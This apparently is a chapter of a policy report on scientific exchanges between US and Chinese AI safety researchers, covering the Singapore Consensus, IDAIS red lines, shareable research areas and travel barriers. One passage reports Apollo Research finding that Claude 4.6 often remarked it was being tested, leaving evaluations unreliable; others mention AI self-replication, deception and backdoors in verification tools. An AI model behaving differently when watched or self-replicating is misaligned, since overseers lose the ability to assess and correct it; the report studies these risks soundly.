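Song and colleagues argue that some safety research is an *area of mutual interest*, meaning that developers gain by sharing it even with competitors. They compare it with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. An AI accident would damage everyone, and some safety methods give little competitive advantage, so a company or country that shares them becomes safer and loses little. The argument draws on work by Ben Bucknall of Oxford and others on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate.

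The Singapore text suggests that companies and governments could, for example, agree on the level of risk that should trigger action, pool reports of serious accidents and warn each other when a new model turns out to be useful to criminals. It also cautions that a method for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model, rather than just testing for them, could be sensitive to share.

The aviation comparison leaves out much of how rivalry between states differs from rivalry between companies. Aircraft makers answer to regulators who can ground their planes, and most countries investigate crashes under common international rules. The United States and China have nothing similar for AI. Governments also break into each other's computer networks, while Boeing and Airbus do not want to crash each other's aircraft. A government that uses AI to break into networks has a reason to keep its best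 methods secret, and may prefer that its rival's defences stay weak. Song and colleagues write that no country benefits when "malicious actors are enabled", but they do not discuss states as attackers.

The claim that safety research gives little commercial advantage is also doubtful. If a Chinese laboratory published a reliable way to stop AI agents from obeying hidden instructions on web pages, accidents would become less likely everywhere, including in China, but American companies could also sell more dependable agents. The second edition of the text describes reliability and security as leading obstacles to the use of agents, so whoever solves them first has something valuable to sell. The claim is more plausible for accident reports and risk thresholds, which help a rival avoid harm without improving its product much.

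Sharing tests also depends on honesty, because one side could publish its less useful tests and withhold the rest while still benefiting from what the other side publishes. The document provides no way to detect this. It also covers only technical questions, not policy.

### The second edition, May 2026

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Singapore announced that it would hold the exchange again (MDDI, *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Participants met on 18 and 19 May. The venue was a hotel on the resort island of Sentosa (IMDA, *International Scientific Exchange 2026*). The resulting text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), came out in July.

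| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the meeting | One day | Two days |
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Committee members | 8, two of them from Chinese institutions | 14, five of them from Chinese institutions |
| People named | 113 | 120, including the secretariat |
| At employers in the United States | 44 | About 35 |
| At employers in China | 15 | 22 |
| At Chinese companies | 0 | 5 |
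| At OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI | 11 | 6 |
| From US federal agencies | 0 | 0 |

Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the safety company RealAI each had one person on the list. Two more came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry. This partly closed the gap from 2025, because engineers from Chinese and American companies now commented on the same text. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which make some of China's strongest models, had no one on the list. Neither did the American company xAI, because Dan Hendrycks, who represented it in 2025, was now listed under the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

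Between the two meetings, Singapore signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group. This did not stop Huawei or Alibaba from taking part, and the number of Chinese contributors rose, though even more Chinese companies might have come if Singapore had not signed.

The organisers also changed the writing team. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI became one of three lead writers, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng joined the writing coordinators. Concordia shared the secretariat, which ran the process, with IMDA and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tegmark represents. Each camp therefore had an organisation in the secretariat alongside the host. A participant who suspected that the draft favoured one side could now complain to someone from their own camp.

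Singapore's reasons for hosting were partly commercial. Teo (2026) said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that Singapore could not outspend the largest investors in AI and would compete by being a place people trust. She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". Around the time of the meeting, the government announced a scheme to accredit private testers of AI systems and updated its guidance on AI agents, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. A host with these aims benefits from a successful meeting regardless of whose wording is adopted, which may help explain why both sides were comfortable with Singapore as host.

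### What changed in the text

The 2026 edition has a fourth research area, *societal resilience*, which covers preparing hospitals, networks and other systems for failures and misuse that nobody has prevented. The 2025 edition covered this briefly under control research. Bengio and colleagues explain the change by saying a growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough.

Their tone is more urgent. They report that new models have increased the number of weaknesses found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. They estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. They believe a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years".

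They also changed what they wrote about loss of control. In 2025 they wrote that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause it. By 2026, behaviour that undermines human control had become a practical problem for testers. When the safety group Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, for example, the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of how the model would behave when it was not being tested.

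A separate *Companion Report on Agentic Risk Management* covers AI agents. It contains ten principles and, for each, describes rules from places including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, and methods that companies use. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo had expected groups of interacting agents to come up.

Some of the principles are familiar from computer security. *Least privilege* means giving an agent access only to what its task requires, so that an agent booking flights cannot read the payroll. *Traceable identity* means an investigator can find out which agent took an action and on whose behalf. *Interruptibility* means a person can stop an agent mid-task. Others are much less mature. Companies know how to restrict one agent's permissions, but researchers are still working out how to keep many agents stable when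 they interact.

This companion report went beyond listing research topics and described how to build agents that people can interrupt. Customers of Alibaba and OpenAI can compare the companies' agents with that description, which they could not do with a recommendation that scientists study interruptibility. The report still has no legal force.

### How much the "consensus" covers

Neither edition binds anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe their edition as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". No company promised to pay for the research, no government promised to share results, and no one has the job of checking what happened afterwards. At the 2026 meeting Teo welcomed offers to fund research projects prioritised in the Consensus, but she named no donors or amounts in her speech.

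The rules were also very different from those of the Cold War security conference in Belgrade, where any of the 35 states could block the final document. In Singapore the writers decided what counted as broad agreement, so they could publish 12 days after a one-day meeting, whereas the Belgrade delegates needed months. But a government that has argued over a sentence has usually decided that it can accept the wording, and no one in Singapore had to make that decision.

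The organisers set out to demonstrate "substantial consensus" about important areas of research, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. That aim gave them little reason to record objections. The document has no dissenting notes and no record of who asked for changes, so a reader cannot tell whether, for example, a Tsinghua professor objected to the line about chips.

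The 2025 text still contains one disagreement, over loss of control. It quotes the Safety Report, which found that some experts consider loss of control implausible in the next several years, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the damage would be so great. Song and colleagues avoided the dispute by agreeing that the risk needs better study. Sceptical and worried scientists can both support that, since each group expects the research to prove it right.

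The 2026 edition is franker about its limits. In a new conclusion, Bengio and colleagues report strong agreement on priorities but concede that "not all contributors agree" on how to rank the research objectives. They add that the document was written in English by people from only some parts of the world. Although the title refers to priorities, the contributors did not settle choices that a research funder with a fixed budget has to make, such as whether to pay for better tests of hacking ability or for safer open-weight models.

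Praise for the text came largely from people involved in it, who know the process best but also have the most reason to call it a success. Xue Lan, a member of the 2025 committee, called it "a promising sign that the global community is coming together". Tegmark told Davies that companies could share their safety concerns without giving away their "secret sauce". IMDA staff argued for the text in *Strengthening global AI Safety*. MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* reports that officials at a later intergovernmental meeting in Singapore called the exchange a vital channel for global dialogue, but MDDI had supported the conference.

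The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the Singapore text left out political questions on purpose. Davies recalls that experts had criticised the Paris declaration as "devoid of any meaning", and sceptics could make a similar complaint about a research list that nobody has to act on. That would be only partly fair, because the Singapore text is detailed enough for a scientist to find a project in it, which is rarely true of a summit declaration, and its writers never claimed that it would restrain a company.

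Bengio and colleagues themselves raise a more serious doubt. They write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but that market incentives were not enough to make companies take those steps. If they are right, a lack of research may not be the main obstacle to safer AI. They therefore ask policymakers to make leading developers report more about their systems, something scientists cannot require even when they agree.

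## Technical agenda or governance agenda

Before inviting participants to an AI meeting, a convener has to decide whether they will discuss only the science or also what companies and governments should do about it. Suppose researchers suspect that a new model can write code for cyberattacks. Participants in a technical meeting would compare ways of measuring that ability. A governance agenda would also cover what test result should make the developer delay the release, who checks the result, and what happens to a country whose companies ignore the limit.

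The choice of agenda affects who attends. A company engineer can explain a testing method without speaking for her employer, but she may need permission to sign a demand that regulators approve her employer's products before release. People who expect to negotiate a joint demand also tend to be less candid, because they have reasons to hide doubts and hold back concessions. But governments may find a joint demand more useful. A legislator who wants to limit dangerous models needs someone to propose the limit, which a list of research problems doesn't do.

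Singapore limited its 2025 and 2026 exchanges to research priorities, while the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have had rules on the agenda from the start.

### What the International Dialogues demanded

The series has had five meetings. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives the dates and signatories of the first four, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

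| Meeting | Who signed | Most political demand |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 people, including Russell, Yao and Zeng Yi; none from a large AI company | Registration of powerful models by law, and immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | About 25, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the former diplomat Fu Ying and staff of Zhipu AI and ByteDance | Five red lines, with access to world markets only for countries that pass an international audit |
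| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | About 30, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson and staff of Anthropic and Zhipu AI | An international body to make states adopt minimum safety measures |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | About 30, including Hinton and staff of Anthropic and the Chinese start-up Stepfun | Worldwide red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and others | A "legal compact" on testing models and delaying their release |

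The Ditchley participants wanted red lines but did not define them. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they recommended shutting down every copy of a system at once if it crossed a line. Nobody knows how to do that with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so the recommendation would probably have restricted open-weight releases.

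Five months later, in Beijing, the participants defined the red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and none should be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses. The market-access demand was meant to enforce these lines by letting countries sell to the world only if an international audit found that their AI rules met a common standard. Having foreign auditors judge American and Chinese law would go far beyond anything the two governments have agreed on AI.

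Gardels prints the Venice recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They describe in more detail how governments could police a developer. If a model's abilities came close enough to a red line to pass an early-warning threshold, its developer would submit a *safety case*, a documented argument that the design keeps the probability of harm low. A government could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training. The participants also wanted global funds for research on safety and on verification, meaning ways for one state to check another's claims about its AI without seeing its secrets. The funds would eventually equal a third of all spending on AI research and development.

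The London participants concentrated on criminals and terrorists. They expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on the level of hacking ability that triggers tests and delays, and to write it into law. The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026, on preventing widespread harm from AI-driven attacks), says the United States and China have a particular responsibility.

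The request was demanding, but the London participants made it easier for rivals to accept. They defined the attackers as non-governmental, so nobody had to discuss hacking by the American or Chinese government. They also asked each leading country to build its own capacity to test models, so the two governments would not have to show each other their most sensitive tests.

### Who signed and who responded

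Most of the known responses came from the Chinese side. In Beijing, the senior Chinese officials who heard about the red lines "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Two months later Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, cited the meeting when it argued for red lines at the official AI summit in Seoul. Ya-Qin Zhang claimed in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as references for policy. As a founder of the series, he has an interest in saying this. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, also reports that the Ditchley and Beijing statements informed later official negotiations.

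The response in Shanghai is harder to interpret. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a risk framework that Concordia published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory days after the 2025 meeting. The framework sets red lines and early warnings for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception, much like the Beijing list. The laboratory had co-hosted the meeting, but its director had already proposed red lines at a conference in 2024. Such a framework also takes more than a week to write, so the Shanghai statement cannot have prompted it, though the Beijing statement might have.

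Two people from CAICT, a research body under China's industry ministry, signed the Shanghai statement. The same week, CAICT updated a set of voluntary safety commitments, and the number of Chinese companies backing them rose from 17 to 22. The companies promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but did not define those risks, so their pledge is much weaker than the statement the CAICT staff had signed as individuals.

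No serving American official signed any of the first four statements, but a few people with links to American companies did. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Dan Hendrycks, then an adviser to xAI, signed in Shanghai. No staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft signed, but staff of all four companies contributed to the 2025 Singapore text.

Chinese companies did the opposite. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing red lines, but no Chinese company contributed to Singapore's text the following year. If a governance agenda drives companies away, it seems to do so mainly on the American side. The meetings also differed in that Chinese executives did not have to travel abroad for the Beijing one, and being listed as a contributor in Singapore committed people to less than signing in Beijing did.

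Domestic politics may also matter. Premier Li Qiang said at the 2025 Shanghai conference that humanity should always control AI, so a Chinese executive who signs a statement about human control is repeating official language. An American executive who signed it would be supporting international rules that the Trump administration opposes.

### Which safety research rivals can share

A meeting that keeps to science can still be unsafe. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives a good account of why. Several of its 22 authors helped run or attended the International Dialogues and so are sympathetic to such meetings, but most of the paper is about what could go wrong.

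In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI research is likewise suitable for sharing when people can separate the useful part from the secret part.

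Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of joint research. It might speed up the development of dangerous AI everywhere. It might help the country that is behind to catch up. It might expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, a team that estimates how much damage an AI system could do to a power grid has to know where the grid is weak. And it might give someone a chance to do harm directly, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The table summarises the last three risks for each area of research, with the paper's conclusion.

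| Area | Helping the rival's AI | Exposing secrets | Opening a door to harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verification*: checking claims about models or data centres | Small if both sides already know what they are checking | Inspectors may see chips and security systems | A rival could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Less challenging |
| *Protocols*: shared procedures, such as for reporting incidents | Minimal if they record common knowledge | Small if the procedures stay general | No direct access to AI systems, but states may bend standards to suit themselves | Less challenging |
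| *Infrastructure*: shared computers and software | A rival could use it for its own AI, though partners might notice | May reveal details of national systems | Tampering, or misuse of computing power | More challenging |
| *Evaluations*: tests of what a model can do | Methods that bring out a model's best performance can also improve it | Tests of hacking ability may draw on secret knowledge | Joint tests may give a rival access to models | More challenging |

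Tests carry the first of these risks because testers try to find the most a model can do. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers then built that instruction into their products. Anyone who wants a model to have a dangerous ability can also use a good test of that ability to measure their progress. But tests for false or biased content reveal very little, so evaluations have to be judged by what they test.

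Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them, which would make backdoors harder to hide. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Data centre inspectors could work under similar limits. Bucknall and colleagues rate infrastructure and evaluations as harder areas for cooperation, but do not conclude that rivals should avoid them.

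These verdicts do not match the division between technical and governance agendas. Tests of dangerous abilities are central to any technical meeting on AI safety but among the hardest things to share. Verification is easier to share, but governments need it mainly when they have an agreement to check. So a convener who bans all discussion of rules makes it harder to explain why anyone should work on verification, one of the safest topics.

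Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that rivals are wrong to wait until they trust each other, because Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections rather than trust. But Zhang Hongjiang, who signed the first three IDAIS statements, said in September 2026 that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because it is not a physical object that people can easily observe. Bucknall and colleagues also say that methods for verifying how countries use AI chips are at an early stage.

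### Politics inside a technical meeting

The main objection to a purely technical meeting is that it leaves out the decisions that matter most. Even if participants agree on an excellent test of hacking ability, a company can still release a model that does alarmingly well on it. This is why the London participants wanted legal limits as well as better tests.

Choosing a test is also partly a political decision. Someone has to decide which harms to count, in which languages, and how many failures are too many. If one test counts criticism of a government as harmful output and another counts refusing to discuss that government as a failure, the two could rank the same models in opposite orders. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister of state, has tried to separate the technical question from the political one. In The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident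 reporting* (2026), he says that evaluations show what a model can do and guard rails determine what it may do. But he also says countries need more consistency on what to measure.

Technical standards can also turn into rules. A World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. Bucknall and colleagues write that Chinese actors, who largely pushed through certain ITU standards, can use this requirement to justify imposing them on foreign companies in China. They describe such misuse as the exception, but the possibility gives every delegation a reason to check the wording of standards closely.

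Singapore hosted a meeting of this kind in April 2026, starting the day after the scientists finished in London. It brought together the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish technical standards for everything from screws to data security. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced that the committee would meet from 20 to 24 April, its first meeting in Southeast Asia, with more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. TechNode Global named the United States and China among the countries taking part.

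Singapore used the occasion to propose a draft standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI. It covers *benchmarking*, in which every system answers the same set of questions, and *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Companies often test in their own ways, so customers cannot easily compare the results. With a common method, a second laboratory could repeat a test to check the result. The standard was "yet to be confirmed" that week, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust* (2026).

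A committee like this can bring together American and Chinese experts without calling the meeting a summit. But MLex reported that officials there acknowledged that technical standards and regulation were converging. If regulators or large customers later require the standard, the people who chose the tests in April will have decided which products pass. Labeling the work technical reduces political attention to that choice, which makes agreement easier but also means that fewer people who care about the result take part.

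### What rules on the agenda can cost

An official who attends a meeting that proposes treaties and limits has to explain at home whether she supports them. President Trump's rejection of global AI rules at Shenzhen made this harder for American officials. Ministries and consulates may also find it easier to approve a trip to a machine-learning workshop, which looks like ordinary academic exchange, than one to a meeting on limiting a strategic technology.

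An engineer who thinks her company's safeguards are weak might admit it to other testers. But if the same group is drafting a demand for compulsory audits, her admission becomes an argument against her employer. She will probably keep quiet, and the group will lose the information it most needs to design a sensible audit.

IDAIS partly avoids these drawbacks by having the scientists finish their text before they meet officials, who can then hear the proposals without having to sign or reject them. Some officials sign anyway, as the head of Singapore's AI safety institute did in Beijing and Venice. A small state with no leading AI developers gives up little by supporting limits on such companies.

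### Singapore's proposal at the United Nations

Singapore itself has raised the idea of a treaty. On 27 September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries "must explore all options", including a framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims, creates institutions and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements, as the 1992 climate convention does.

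According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, Balakrishnan said that countries might also need an international institution for AI. It would combine some of the ITU's work setting technical standards with some of the International Atomic Energy Agency's work checking that states keep their promises. He thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He suggested starting with a shared scientific understanding of what AI can do, comparable tests, and quick cross-border reporting of serious incidents.

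CNA's headline is stronger than the minister's position. Balakrishnan told reporters afterwards that it was too early to conclude whether a convention was necessary. Three days before the UN speech, Tan had told a forum in Singapore that the aim was not to make every country regulate AI in the same way. Singapore had also joined more than 20 countries in backing a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of the most advanced models. These positions suggest that Singapore wants some international rules but has not settled on their form.

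Balakrishnan wanted the United Nations to play a central role, which is closer to Beijing's stated preference than to Washington's. Singapore's membership of Pax Silica, however, aligns it more closely with Washington. Kydd's argument implies that such mixed sympathies can help Singapore convince both governments, though they also give each government grounds for complaint.

### Whether a convener can propose rules

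A convener that proposes terms is also mediating. Singapore convened the scientists in May 2026 and moved towards mediation in September, but in a different forum, where Balakrishnan spoke for one of the UN's 193 member states. No engineer from Huawei or Google DeepMind had to accept his idea to take part in Singapore's research exchange.

The April meeting was more delicate because Singapore proposed its own draft while hosting. But the committee belongs to ISO and IEC, and national bodies decide what becomes a standard, so Singapore could not impose its text.

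The founders of IDAIS combine the roles more completely, since they both convene the meetings and sign the demands. Two of the four work at Tsinghua and two in the West, which protects the series against the charge that it favours one country. But a Chinese or American official who thinks red lines would hold back useful technology could still reasonably see the meetings as a campaign for regulation.

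Cold War experience suggests that a third party can propose terms without losing its role. Moscow kept working with the neutral states that drafted compromises at Belgrade, even after rejecting one of their drafts. But Singapore could risk its position if it made support for a convention a condition of attending its research exchanges, or wrote a convention into the draft.

If Singapore holds another exchange, the guest list will be the first evidence of whether Balakrishnan's UN speech discouraged anyone from attending. It will be hard to interpret, though, because the large American developers had already supplied fewer contributors in 2026 than in 2025, months before he spoke.

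## Visas, travel bans and sanctions as barriers to attendance

People invited to a meeting may want to attend and still be unable to, because several offices must approve their travel. For example, two hypothetical guests invited to a two-day AI safety meeting in Singapore might be a professor at a public university in Beijing who studies how to control AI agents, and an American who tests models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is part of NIST, a standards agency in the Commerce Department.

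| Step | Who can stop the Chinese professor | Who can stop the American researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The university's personnel department | Her manager, and the official who approves travel |
| Ministry or agency | The ministry above the university | The Commerce Department's leadership; the US embassy in Singapore |
| Passport and exit | The university, if it holds his passport; border officers enforcing an exit ban | The State Department, which issues official passports. She needs no exit permission |
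| Host visa | Nobody, for a stay of up to 30 days, though a border officer can turn him away | Nobody, with the same exception |
| Sanctions and export controls | The organiser, if his employer is on a US sanctions list; China's commerce ministry, if he reveals controlled technology | Her agency's lawyers |
| Devices | The university's security staff | Her agency's computer security staff |

### The American researcher

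Under a February 2025 executive order, most US federal employees can attend a conference at public expense only after the official who approves their travel has justified the trip in writing. If the conference is in Singapore, the US embassy there must then clear the visit. If Singapore's government offers to pay for an employee's hotel, the employee's agency must decide whether to allow it.

Political leaders can also decide not to send anyone. No one from a US federal agency is listed in either Singapore text, though the lists don't show whether agencies refused permission, declined an invitation or never received one.

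Similar rules apply at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Most scientists there work for contractors, but the department still has to approve their official trips abroad. Since 2011, Congress has restricted NASA's bilateral cooperation with China. NASA has generally interpreted this as allowing multilateral meetings, so a third country can make a trip possible by inviting people from a dozen states rather than only Americans and Chinese.

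American export controls apply to the movement of people mainly when a conversation transfers technology, according to National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*. An attendee's lawyers will therefore care more about what she discusses than about her destination. Published research is generally exempt, so she can discuss a paper freely but not necessarily the unpublished test behind it.

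A US Commerce Department official may have to leave her usual laptop at home and take a loaned one. The ban reported in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* (Freifeld, 2025) could also affect the meeting itself. If a Chinese colleague wants to show her a weakness in DeepSeek's chatbot, she may not be able to open it on her work laptop.

### The Chinese professor

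A Chinese professor invited to a meeting abroad may not hold his own passport. *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy* (Nye and Sun, 2026) examined internal rules on private foreign travel from a ministry, a provincial department and a university. Staff handed their passports to the personnel department, which approved each trip separately, and they needed new approval to change an itinerary. The documents date from 2015 to 2017 and rules vary by institution, but they show why a convener should not change a meeting's dates a month beforehand.

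A regulation in force since 15 September 2026, State Council Order No. 841, lets China's commerce ministry and other departments bar citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum length for such a ban. For offences abroad that endanger national security, it allows a ban of six months to three years, starting when the person returns to China. The text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) also lets officials withhold notice of a ban when notice could affect national security. The professor could therefore be stopped at the airport without warning, and the convener would find out only afterwards.

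The same regulation makes whoever writes an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy, and National Law Review reports fines of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan for organisations that issue false ones. It is unclear how Chinese officials would enforce this against a foreign convener. But if a convener describes a meeting on treaty limits as a machine-learning workshop to make the trip easier to approve, the guest could now face serious trouble at home.

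Order 841 is narrower than some headlines suggested. The lawyers 宋 and 管 point out in *841 号令深度解读* ("Order 841 in depth", 2026) that it creates no general requirement for permission to leave the country. Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026) reports the same assurance from the immigration administration. Critics worry about the order's vague terms. ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) reports that Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, said national security is now so broadly defined that people could easily face bans without even the basic protections in the text. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said outsiders would learn how China uses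 the rules only once there were cases.

### What is known about controls on AI companies

If the professor worked for a leading AI company, he would probably face more obstacles, but the evidence for these comes mostly from anonymous sources.

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, as summarised in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets or that the United States would have them detained as bargaining chips, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request. They discouraged executives from visiting the United States or its allies unless the trip was essential, and those who went had to report their plans first and tell the authorities afterwards what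 they had done and whom they had met. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to the Paris summit that February. GZERO Media (2025) described the advice as warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang rather than a formal ban.

This advice gives a neutral host an advantage unrelated to its visa rules. Britain and France are American allies, while Switzerland and Singapore have no mutual defence treaty with the United States, so a Chinese executive may find a trip to Geneva easier to justify than one to London. But the duty to report back is a problem wherever the meeting is held, because the other participants then have reason to assume that Beijing will hear what they said.

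Reports emerged in March 2025 that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government had ordered this, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 staff were affected.

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing strategically important work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026). In September, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the requirement now covered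 some spouses and children and that officials planned to add more people over time. The industry ministry had not responded to Bloomberg's questions.

China's government has published Order 841 but has not publicly confirmed the approval system for company staff. Several news organisations reported the system, but most were relaying Bloomberg, so they add little independent support. The best-documented case involves Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities summoned its two co-founders to Beijing in March 2026 and barred them from leaving during a review of the company's sale to Meta. Nye and Sun cite the Financial Times for this.

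Despite the reported controls, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei all had contributors at the May 2026 exchange in Singapore, about a week before Bloomberg's first report. Travel controls could explain DeepSeek's absence, but the company had no contributor in 2025 either.

### American visas and the people they keep out

American visa rules matter most when the United States hosts a meeting. In May 2020, President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. By September 2020, the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation. The Biden administration kept it in force.

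Most people who fly in for a conference use a business visitor visa, which the proclamation does not cover. But a consular officer can refuse that visa or take so long over security checks that the applicant misses the meeting.

In May 2025 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that his department would revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Trump said within weeks that Chinese students were welcome. The announcement may still have affected meetings outside the United States. A Chinese doctoral student in California can fly to Singapore without difficulty, but if her American visa has expired she needs a new one to return to her laboratory, which makes attending a meeting in a neutral country risky.

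Conference organisers rarely publish how many attendees they lose to visa problems. The best-known figures come from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, and concern African rather than Chinese researchers. According to press reports at the time, Canada refused visas to dozens of people who planned to attend a NeurIPS workshop for Black researchers in Montreal in 2018, and to more than a dozen when the conference met in Vancouver the next year. Canada had no technological rivalry with these researchers' countries, so ordinary visa decisions can keep guests out even when the host has no political motive.

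In 2025 NeurIPS added an official second site in Mexico City to its main conference in San Diego, citing rising attendance and visa problems. Chinese researchers could apply to a Mexican consulate instead of an American one, but most still needed a visa if they didn't already have a valid one for the United States or a few other countries.

NeurIPS has three sites for its December 2026 conference. It accepted 48 workshops for Sydney, 28 for Paris and 26 for Atlanta, and nearly all of them got their organisers' first choice of city (NeurIPS, 2026). The published acceptance rates imply that about three-quarters of proposals were for Sydney or Paris. Sydney also had more rooms, so this share is weak evidence that organisers wanted to avoid the United States.

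### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

Sanctions can keep a scientist out of a conference even after his employer and border officers have let him travel. On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook saying that its California-based foundation had to obey US law. According to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, the handbook barred submissions from people or institutions on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, and from anyone affiliated with them. The SDN list is the US Treasury's main blacklist, and Americans may not do business with those on it.

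The link in the NeurIPS rule did not match the rule's wording. It led to a Treasury database covering more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) explains that the database included dozens of Chinese entities, and that the rule seemed to shut out companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. The Treasury had put these two on a separate list that bars Americans from investing in them but does not forbid reviewing their papers.

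That probably explains a mistake in some early coverage. UDN's *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議* ("Top AI conference refuses papers from sanctioned institutions") relayed a Caixin report that Huawei and SenseTime were on the SDN list itself. It also reported that NeurIPS had moved the sanctions check from publication, where staff handled cases individually, to submission, so authors would have faced it before anyone read their papers.

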